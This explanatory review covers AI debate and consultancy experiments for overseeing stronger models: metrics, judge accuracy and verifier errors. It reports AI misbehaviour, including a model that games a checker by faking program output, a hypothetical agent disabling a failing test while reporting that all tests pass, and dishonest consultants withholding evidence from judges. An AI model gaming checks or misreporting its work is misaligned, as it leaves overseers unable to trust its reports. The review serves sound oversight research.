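Suppose the judge in the opening example gives the consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 whichever answer the consultant argues for. The agent score difference is then log 0.8 − log 0.8, which is zero. If the judge instead gives 0.8 when the consultant argues for the true answer and 0.6 when it argues for the false one, the difference is 0.29, using natural logarithms, and the consultant does somewhat better by being truthful.

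Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues invented a protocol called OpenTrust to show what is wrong with judge accuracy. In OpenTrust, the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90 percent of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would be equally accurate on them. Sudhir and colleagues argue that it would beat any protocol with a weak judge and a strong AI, although it involves no oversight. Its agent score difference is zero, because the judge believes the AI whether or not it is telling the truth.

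The measure also makes direct answering a meaningful baseline. A judge who never hears from the AI and gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 must give the false one 0.4, for an agent score difference of 0.41. That is higher than the 0.29 from the consultancy above, so the AI would have a stronger incentive to tell the truth if the judge ignored its arguments. When two copies of a model debate by speaking at the same time, the judge sees the same debate whichever copy we score. The two probabilities therefore again add up to 1, and the agent score difference increases with the probability the judge gives the true answer.

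Logarithms become infinite when a judge gives an answer a probability of zero. For their experiment, the researchers therefore used a version based on the Brier score, which measures squared error. Their formula simplifies to

2 × (p(true) − p(false))

with a maximum of 2. This is twice Youden's J, with probabilities in place of acceptance rates. It follows that if the sides are random and we average the probability that the judge gives to the truth, we get the same ranking of protocols as with this version of the agent score difference. The new measure makes the most difference where the AI chooses its side. The two versions can also disagree. The consultancy with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6 scored lower than the unaided judge on the logarithmic version, but both score 0.4 on this one.

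### A test with a calculator

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The five agent set-ups were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge never had a calculator, so two of the set-ups added a gap in tools to the gap in ability.

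The results below use the Brier version. "Single argument" means that the judge reads one argument and cannot ask questions, which is a simple model of training on human ratings.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| Single argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but its lead over direct answering was small. By the formula above, the judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 0.81 without help and 0.84 to 0.86 after a debate. A comparison with consultancy alone would have made debate's advantage look much larger.

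The researchers suggest that consultancy did so badly because asking questions exposed the judge to manipulation. The instructions may also have contributed, because they told the consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and the prompt for debaters and single arguments contained no such statement. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the wording.

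The calculator also may not have mattered much. The wrong answers were supposed to contain conceptual mistakes, because debaters with calculators would easily catch arithmetic errors. But a judge doesn't need a calculator to notice a conceptual mistake such as adding instead of subtracting. A better test of a gap in tools between judge and debaters would use problems where the tool reveals the error.

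Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also looked at whether the incentive to be truthful grows as the AI becomes more persuasive. They measured persuasiveness by the AI's average score with the judge, weighted by how often it would argue for each answer. To estimate those weights, they assumed that the AI argues for the truth with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−D/β</sup>)

where *D* is the agent score difference and β sets how weakly the AI responds to incentives. With a very large β it picks sides at random, and with a β near zero it always picks the side that pays better. In debate, more persuasive agents had larger agent score differences. In consultancy the slope ranged from −7.2 to 6.8 across the four versions, which with only five agents looks like noise.

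The researchers call the experiment a small demonstration and recommend more questions, more judges and harder tasks. They also note that an average can hide rare failures. A protocol might reward honesty on 99 questions and deception on the hundredth, and that one could be where a model inserts a security hole into a program. They propose examining the worst agent score differences as well as the average.

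### Scores for accepting and rejecting answers

In many recent experiments, the AI produces its own answer and the judge accepts or rejects it. The judge can accept a right answer (true positive, TP), accept a wrong one (false positive, FP), reject a wrong one (true negative, TN) or reject a right one (false negative, FN).

Accuracy can be misleading here because right answers may be much more common than wrong ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts all 100 is 80% accurate, and so is a judge who accepts 64 of the right answers and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones.

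| | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.51 |

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers:

F1(right) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1(wrong) = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

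Macro-F1 gives right and wrong answers equal weight, however rare the wrong ones are, so a judge who never rejects anything gets zero for half of the score. Elasky and colleagues used it for their code and logic debates because the share of right answers varied between tasks and because consultancy made judges more inclined to agree. One drawback is that judges with no skill can get different scores. If 80 percent of the answers are right, a judge who accepts 80 percent of them at random would score 0.50, compared with 0.44 for accepting everything. A small rise in macro-F1 therefore may not mean that the judge has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

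The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge, −1 for one who is always wrong, and 0 on average for one who guesses. If a judge accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0. Kenton and colleagues tracked the coefficient during their 2026 training runs because it uses all four counts (right and wrong answers, accepted and rejected), can show when a judge has become too harsh or too lenient, and depends less than accuracy does on the share of answers that are right.

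The coefficient still depends somewhat on the share of right answers. A judge who accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.60 if half of the answers are right, 0.51 if 80 percent are, and 0.31 if 95 percent are. So the coefficient may fall as a model improves during training, even though the judge is as good as before. Reporting the two acceptance rates separately would show this.

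Performance gap recovered places a protocol between a baseline and a ceiling:

(protocol − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The share of the gap recovered is useful because a gain of two points means more when only three were available than when twenty were. In the 2026 experiments, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.63 percent when a judge assessed its solutions alone, 74.74 percent with debate, and 77.30 percent, the ceiling, when the researchers rewarded it using the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of a possible 4.67 points, or 45 percent. When the gap is this small, the percentage is sensitive to error in the ceiling, which here came from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85 percent, the lower end of the interval that Kenton and colleagues give, debate would have recovered 66 percent of the gap.

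### Why false acceptances usually cost more

All the scores above treat the two kinds of error roughly alike, but the errors have different effects when verdicts serve as rewards. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The model can still earn that reward by finding a right answer that the judge recognises. If it finds a wrong answer that the judge accepts, it has an incentive to produce similar ones.

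Much of the evidence comes from training in which a program or another model checks the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in such checkers. Random errors mostly slow learning, by an amount that depends on Youden's J. Errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. The survey also found that language models used as checkers tend to be lenient. On one set of mathematics problems, such a checker accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones.

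Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed the difference by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately adding errors to the checker. When the checker rejected right answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", one model learned to write something resembling a computer program and make up its output. That model's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a perfect checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its responses with it but still did the arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

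The evidence is weaker for errors that a model cannot exploit. One study in the survey compared checkers with the same J and found that false acceptances did somewhat more harm. The final score was 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a similar test on programming tasks with random errors. The best score was 0.896 when the checker rejected half of the right programs and accepted 5 percent of the wrong ones, and 0.878 when the two rates were swapped. The paper warns against generalizing from such differences, partly because swapping the rates also changes the checker's overall accuracy unless half of the programs are right.

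A judge can also be reliable in only one direction. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models checked their own answers to olympiad problems. The answers they rejected were nearly always wrong, but they caught only 9 to 13 percent of the wrong answers. The paper recommends trusting rejections and treating acceptances as unproven. If an experimenter reported only how often the rejections were correct, these checkers would look excellent.

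### Whether a model told to lie resembles a dishonest one

Assigned roles and the agent score difference both depend on a model defending a false answer when told to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only if current models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well.

The case for this assumption is mainly practical. By assigning roles, researchers can get as many misleading arguments as they need, on questions they choose. If they wait for the AI to choose a wrong answer by itself, they get fewer cases, and those tend to involve hard questions. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges did worse against consultants who had chosen the wrong answer than against consultants assigned to it. They suspect this happened because the questions were harder, which is unrelated to dishonesty. When researchers assign roles, the side the AI defends doesn't depend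 on how hard the question is.

The main objection is that models lie badly when told to. Khan and colleagues found that debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting the prompts and choosing the most defensible wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with models trained only to be helpful, because honesty training may also have handicapped the dishonest side. If the models lie badly, judges will seem better at spotting lies than they would be against an AI practiced at deception.

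Kenton and colleagues saw some of this clumsiness in their 2026 training experiments, where they told a model to give wrong final answers and rewarded it for convincing the judge. At first its arguments contained inexplicable leaps of logic and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. Later in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, apparently because that was an easier way to convince the judge. But a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors when a weakened judge believed them. Kenton and colleagues call such prompts a relatively mild test and leave models that learned dishonesty in training to future work.

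Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that a debater who defends a false answer is lying only if it believes the answer is false. They asked four models for their views on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeatedly and in different words, and then had the models debate both sides. The models won more often when they argued for what they already believed. Yet when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better.

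This also matters for questions with known answers, because the model may be wrong about them. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the model chose the wrong answer to 29 percent of the questions that involved images. On those questions, the supposedly dishonest debater defended the answer that the model itself would have given and probably believed, while the debater assigned the correct answer argued against it. Experimenters could ask the model for its own answer before each debate and separately score the debates on questions it got wrong.

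Elasky and colleagues avoided simulating dishonesty by having the proposer defend its own solution and letting the critic agree with it. The wrong answers that reach the judge are therefore honest mistakes, so the experiment tests whether a judge can supervise a capable but fallible AI. A dishonest AI could selectively leave out evidence, as the consultants in Khan and colleagues' experiment did.

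## Hiding information from the judge

In 2018, most AI systems were worse than people at any task worth debating. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed giving the debaters information that the judge could not see and limiting how much of it they could reveal. In their words, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". Researchers call this gap in knowledge information asymmetry. It is easy to create and works even when the judge is as capable as the debaters, so an experimenter can use the best judge available.

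### A story the judge cannot read

The experiment usually uses stories and hard questions from QuALITY. The experimenter keeps two of the four answers to each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Two debaters read the whole story, and each defends one answer. The judge sees only the question, the two answers and what the debaters write. Old science fiction works well because general knowledge is little help in guessing what happens in an unfamiliar story.

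Because the judge can't see the story, a debater could invent a different one. To prevent this, experimenters let the debaters quote the text and have a program check the quotations. In Khan and colleagues' version, the debater puts each quotation between tags. The program labels a quotation as verified if exactly the same words appear in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and as unverified otherwise. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

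*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gives an example in which this check confirms that a quotation is real but doesn't settle which answer is right. An alien ship has carried off some people, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. Both sides quoted the passage in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, which fits both answers.

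The honest side also claimed that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no quotation can prove. A judge who cannot read the story has to rely on the opponent to quote a mention if there is one, and can take the opponent's failure to do so as evidence that there isn't.

A real quotation can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a judge may confirm that a statement is accurate and still accept a misleading interpretation that a debater chose strategically.

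### Two experiments that found no gain

In the first experiments, judges could see the story only briefly. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

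The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. They saw the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. They did best with the story and the quotations. In about half of the questions, one wrong answer had both fooled hurried readers and seemed the most tempting to careful readers. On those questions, judges were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with quotations, and 71.7 percent with quotations and arguments.

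The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, though responding is arguably the point of a debate. In the two-turn experiment, new writers added a rebuttal to each argument. Parrish and colleagues also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges were right 74.8 percent of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8 percent when they also saw the opening arguments, and 72.2 percent after the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant, even when the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure.

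The judges may have had less use for arguments because they could skim the story and already had the most relevant passages in front of them. Bad writing probably does not explain the result, since two people rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average.

### Human debaters and a fully hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from judges. Judges started with almost no idea of the answer, and their initial confidence was between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates. The debaters and judges were 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. Consultants were randomly assigned sides and got twice as much space.

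Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. Their score was

log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. The penalty matters because a debate that goes on long enough would reveal the whole story.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
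| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, judges' accuracy was ten percentage points higher in debate than in consultancy (*p* = 0.04). Their scores averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer a probability of one half would score −1, so judges in consultancies did worse than this on average, even though they were right about three times in four. They lost points for using extra rounds and for sometimes being confident in the wrong answer.

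Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, mostly by leaving things out. In 52 percent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal key evidence. Asking for it directly often does not work, because if the consultant replies that nothing in the story contradicts their answer, the judge cannot tell whether that is true.

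The mistakes in debates had other causes. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In a third, the judge had stopped after one round, or right after changing their mind, before anyone could respond. Michael and colleagues suggest that better debaters could fix the first problem and a rule requiring another round could fix the second.

GPT-4 produced no such difference between the protocols, apparently because it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74 percent when it defended the right one. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. Michael and colleagues see a trend, because judges were more accurate with skilled people than with GPT-4 in debate and less accurate in consultancy. But they compared only two levels of skill, and neither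 GPT-4 result differed significantly from the human ones.

The comparison between debate and consultancy was also somewhat uneven. The researchers collected debates from February to August 2023 but only developed the consultancy condition in June, and the participants changed in the meantime. The experiment also can't show why debate helped here when it hadn't helped Parrish and colleagues, because Michael and colleagues made several changes at once. They hid the whole story, allowed questions, and let debates continue for as long as the judge wanted. They also changed the baseline from quotations alone to a single advocate.

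### Model debaters and more persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models so they could vary the debaters' skill. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model in early 2024 that is now outdated. For each turn, it wrote 16 arguments, and a second model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds. Debaters could use 150 words per turn and consultants 300, so judges read the same amount under both protocols.

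The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The researchers didn't select judges by accuracy because that would have meant using the answer key. In the final test, the 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
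| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Full story | – | 92.5% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both human and model judges by 28 points. But the human judges gained 18 of those points from a consultant alone, even though the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, and adding an opponent gave them the other ten. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate didn't change their accuracy. This surprised the researchers, since questions should steer the debaters towards whatever the judge is unsure about.

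To study persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters of different strengths out of four models. They varied how many arguments each debater could choose from, or had a model criticise and improve the drafts. The debaters then played a tournament, arguing both sides of each question, and the researchers rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. On this scale, the chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

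1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>2</sub> − *E*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>)

where *E* is a debater's rating, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64 percent of the time. Calculating the ratings requires only the judge's verdicts and no answer key.

Debaters did better when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a stronger debater argued against each other. If this held generally, developers could get more accurate verdicts simply by training AIs to win debates. In consultancy, however, selecting the most convincing arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one, and accuracy fell.

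The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, and the less persuasive ones were more likely to make quotations up. So the measure of persuasiveness partly reflected skill at finding real evidence, which helps an honest debater more. In a domain without a quotation checker, a more persuasive debater might only be better at lying.

A gullible judge may also partly explain the fall in consultancy. A researcher who worked on a follow-up said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge had believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Given the judge's accuracy of 54 percent, this implies that it accepted roughly 94 percent of right answers and 86 percent of wrong ones. However, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a calibrated judge and debaters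 trained against copies of themselves, and again found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

### Debating a picture

Language adds complications, such as a model's tendency not to lie. An experiment with images avoids them, because the debaters can only choose which parts of a picture to reveal.

In the 2018 version, Irving and colleagues used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Two debaters saw the digit. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could not fake a pixel, so each revealed pixel worked like a verified quotation. After four or six pixels, the judge, a small neural network, picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. The debaters were search programs rather than neural networks. Before each move, they tried out thousands of continuations and could consult the judge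 as they did so.

The researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. It recognised 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels and 48.2 percent from four. After debates that revealed the same number of pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent with six and 85.2 percent with four. A debate counted as a success only if the honest player could beat all nine possible lies. The liar had to name a digit in advance. Without this rule, the liar could win by getting the judge to believe any wrong digit, and accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4 percent.

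Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything but reveal only one pixel each. For example, the honest debater might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar might reply that it is a blade of grass. The honest debater could then point out that grass would continue above and below the spot. Eventually the two would disagree about the colour of one pixel, and revealing it would settle the matter. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult. A debater who could disprove a claim with one pixel but didn't was in effect admitting that the claim was true.

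The MNIST comparison has a weakness, though, because its baseline uses random pixels, while in a debate an honest player chooses half the pixels. Some of the improvement might come from choosing pixels intelligently, with or without an opponent.

A 2026 reworking of the experiment added consultancy to test this. The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. They used six sets of images: digits, clothing and photographs of objects, each in its original form and in a version altered to remove simple statistical cues. The consultant named a category and chose all four cells. In the two-turn debate, the first agent named a category and revealed two cells, then an opponent revealed two more to undermine that answer. The main measure was how often the consultant or first agent named the right category, because a developer would end up using that answer.

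The experimenters first kept the judge fixed, as in 2018, and had the agents play perfectly by searching every sequence of moves. They then trained a separate judge for each protocol so that it could learn how the agents choose evidence. Each of these judges also saw which category the agent had named. Searching every sequence was now too slow, so the experimenters limited each protocol to 1,296 candidate selections per image.

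| How often the agent names the right category | Consultancy | Two-turn debate |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fixed judge | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Altered clothing images, fixed judge | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Digits, trained judge | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| Altered clothing images, trained judge | 75.5% | 75.4% |

With the fixed judge, debate beat consultancy on all six sets of images, by about 5 to 23 points. That judge had learned from random cells and treated the consultant's selection as if it were random. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, and a consultant who can search them all will often find an unusual combination that makes a shirt look like a bag. In debate, an opponent who chooses half of the cells can usually prevent this.

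But the experimenters could prevent it more simply by averaging the fixed judge's verdicts over all 58,905 selections, without anyone choosing evidence. This was about as accurate as debate, with 93.5 percent on the digits and 72.5 percent on the altered clothing images. Once the judge had learned how the agents choose evidence, debate also had no clear advantage over consultancy. Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn ones, and the experimenters could not explain why.

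It is debatable which judge is more realistic. Human judges resemble the trained judge in knowing that debaters select their evidence. But the trained judge learned from the correct labels while the agents played, and Irving and colleagues had avoided this by keeping their judge fixed. The 2026 experimenters trained theirs to test the theory behind debate, which assumes a judge who is limited only in computing power and not easily fooled. They also warn that pictures may be unusually easy. A few random cells of a picture usually favour the true category, whereas a few random lines from a novel rarely answer a question about its plot. A consultant therefore has little to gain from lying about a picture.

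### Finding evidence or following an argument

The main objection to these experiments is that debate may help the judge only by supplying missing facts. If so, a good search engine might do as well, and we would learn little from the results about whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the AI's reasoning.

Khan and colleagues gave judges the debaters' quotations only, their arguments only, or both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. Adding arguments to the quotations made verdicts less accurate because it gave the dishonest side more opportunity to persuade. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on the quotations. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had similarly found that quotations helped their judges and arguments did not.

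In these experiments, debate helped only when the judge was missing information. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge scored 92.5 percent when it could read the full story and 76 percent when it relied on a debate about it. Kenton and colleagues also found no advantage for debate over giving the judge the text. Khan and colleagues also tried debates in which the judge and debaters were all GPT-4 and none had extra information. On nine of ten benchmarks, the judge did worse than a single model answering alone. They suggest that such a judge can rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate.

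The objection goes too far, because revealing more of the story cannot explain debate's advantage over consultancy. In the experiment of Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5 percent, yet judges were right more often with debate. They did better because someone with the opposite interest had chosen half of the evidence.

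Unlike a search engine, the AI that a judge has to oversee might favor a false answer. If it does, it will look for passages that support that answer. Debate deals with this problem even when the debaters can only quote the text, because each side can show what the other left out. A single model that picks passages without being told to defend an answer would be a better control than the search engine. If judges did as well with its passages as with the debaters' quotations, debate would be unnecessary for models that can be trusted to search fairly.

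However, the objection is right about reasoning. The 2026 image experiment tested this on a small scale by letting the agents attach a one-bit signal to each cell they revealed. The trained judges did not become noticeably more accurate, and the signals mostly repeated the category the agent had named. The experimenters point out that a judge with unlimited computing power would never need arguments, because it could work out everything that follows from its evidence. Arguments are useful to a judge who has the evidence but cannot work out what follows from it. Hiding a story deprives the judge of evidence, so it is a poor way to test whether debate helps with reasoning.

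### Real overseers also see only part of the record

One reply is that people who oversee AI systems are short of evidence too. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to fix a program overnight. By morning it has run several thousand commands and reported that all the tests pass. The engineer could understand any of the commands but doesn't have time to read them all. If a second AI reads the log and quotes the line where the first one disabled a failing test, the engineer can see the problem without any special ability.

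The log plays the role of the hidden story here, and a program could likewise check quotations from it. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* therefore proposes partial observability as a proxy for the limits of human oversight. It calls for benchmarks in which the judge sees only some of an agent's actions, and gives the experiment by Michael and colleagues as an example. On this view, information asymmetry is one of the real difficulties of oversight as well as a stand-in for superior intelligence.

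The reply depends on a log that the AI cannot edit, since otherwise a matching quotation would prove nothing. The relevant evidence also has to be short. Michael and colleagues' debaters could settle most questions by quoting a few sentences, but if sabotage were spread over hundreds of harmless-looking changes, there might be no single line that reveals it.

Khan and colleagues note that a model may know things from its training that it cannot trace to a source. Michael and colleagues give the example of expert intuition, which comes from many cases and may be impossible to justify briefly. A model trained on thousands of recordings might correctly recognise a faulty engine from its sound but have nothing to quote. Carro and colleagues add that future AIs will probably surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in knowledge. They argue that experiments should reproduce several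 of these differences instead of relying on hidden information alone.

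## Using a judge less capable than the models it judges

To test whether a protocol helps a judge with reasoning, experimenters show the judge the same material as the AI and pick a judge that is worse at the task. Researchers call this gap in ability capability asymmetry. For example, a weak judge that sees a programming problem and a proposed solution has all the evidence it needs but may still be unable to tell whether the program works.

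### Creating and measuring the gap

The simplest method is to use a smaller or older model as the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did across nine datasets in 2024. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for every debater and chose judges that ranked below it on public leaderboards, from GPT-5.2 down to a Gemma model with four billion parameters. Experimenters can also handicap the judge by limiting its time, preventing step-by-step reasoning, or withholding a tool, as in the calculator experiment. Carro and colleagues prefer leaderboards because rankings reflect many abilities, including persuasion, whereas withholding a calculator mainly creates a gap in arithmetic. But a leaderboard does not show which abilities differ on a given task.

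Experimenters occasionally handicap the AI rather than the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a training experiment in which the model could already solve most of the mathematics problems. They suspect this is why the experimenters limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words.

Experimenters can measure the gap between a judge and the models it judges by comparing their numbers of parameters, their solve rates (how often each solves the task by itself), their accuracy in classifying other models' answers as right or wrong, or their ratings from head-to-head contests.

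These measures can disagree. In the 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge a larger Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The smaller model solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems, slightly more than the larger model did at the start of training, but the larger model soon overtook it.

Solve rates can also mislead because a judge has to check an answer, not find one. For example, someone who can't solve a sudoku can easily check a completed one.

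### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its experiments used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model, the proposer, proposed a solution to each problem, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After two more rounds of argument, a weaker model from the same company judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

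| Debaters and judge | Task | Debaters' solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Critic's lead in classifying | Macro-F1 gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 11.1 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 15.1 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | −3.5 | 1.4 |
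| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 1.5 | −0.2 |

The last two columns are in percentage points. The critic's lead, calculated here from the published error rates, is its accuracy in classifying solutions minus the judge's accuracy when the judge sees only the solution.

Debate helped in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two, although the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about three to five points. The larger Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt for the judge, so the gains in the three pairings where debate helped range from about 7 to 16 points.

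Neither the gap in size nor the gap in solve rate between debaters and judge predicts where debate helped. Debate helped the judge of the larger Qwen debaters, which had about 3.5 times as many parameters as their judge, but not the judge of the smaller Qwen debaters, which had nearly nine times as many as theirs. The larger Qwen pairing and the gpt-oss pairing had almost the same gap in solve rate, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but only the Qwen judge benefited.

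The critic's lead over the unaided judge in telling right solutions from wrong ones fits the results much better. This lead was at least 11 points in every pairing where debate helped and below two points in the others. The researchers therefore propose, as a first condition, that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at this task.

Their other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of the code transcripts and all the logic transcripts, and recorded whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing a program or deriving a puzzle's rule. No human checked these ratings. In the three successful pairings, the judge had done some of its own work in at least 91 percent of its correct verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82 percent of its correct verdicts after a consultancy, but only 31 percent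 after a debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate was 67 percent after a consultancy and 53 percent after a debate.

In one gpt-oss debate, the program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out this failure, but the judge wrote a table of test cases that relied on a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99 percent confidence. By contrast, when the critic in another debate argued that a program for building trees would accept impossible requests, the larger Qwen judge made up a small example, traced the program through it and found the error.

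Where debate helped, the share of verdicts that wrongly accepted a solution fell by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds changed few verdicts. On code, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not significantly change the larger Qwen judge's score compared with using a single consultant, and it lowered the smallest one's score by 5.6 points.

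Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment cannot show whether each is necessary. A better test would include a pairing of a critic that has a large lead with a judge that doesn't check, or of a careful judge with a critic that has no lead. The researchers say that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law.

### Mathematics and a capability threshold

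Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal at first left mathematics out of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), partly because a solution in their pilot debates could reach the right answer through an unproven step. In their June 2026 update, they added three collections of olympiad-style problems, after correcting many of the answers in one of them, and gave the problems to the Qwen and gpt-oss pairings. The table shows the judges' macro-F1.

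| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The two larger judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. Including the earlier results, debate has succeeded in five of eight combinations of models and task. But consultancy is a poor baseline here because the consultant's defence made all three judges worse, apparently by persuading them to accept wrong solutions. Only Qwen3.5-35B did better with debate than when it saw the solution alone, by about five points. Debate made no difference to gpt-oss-20B and made Qwen3-4B worse.

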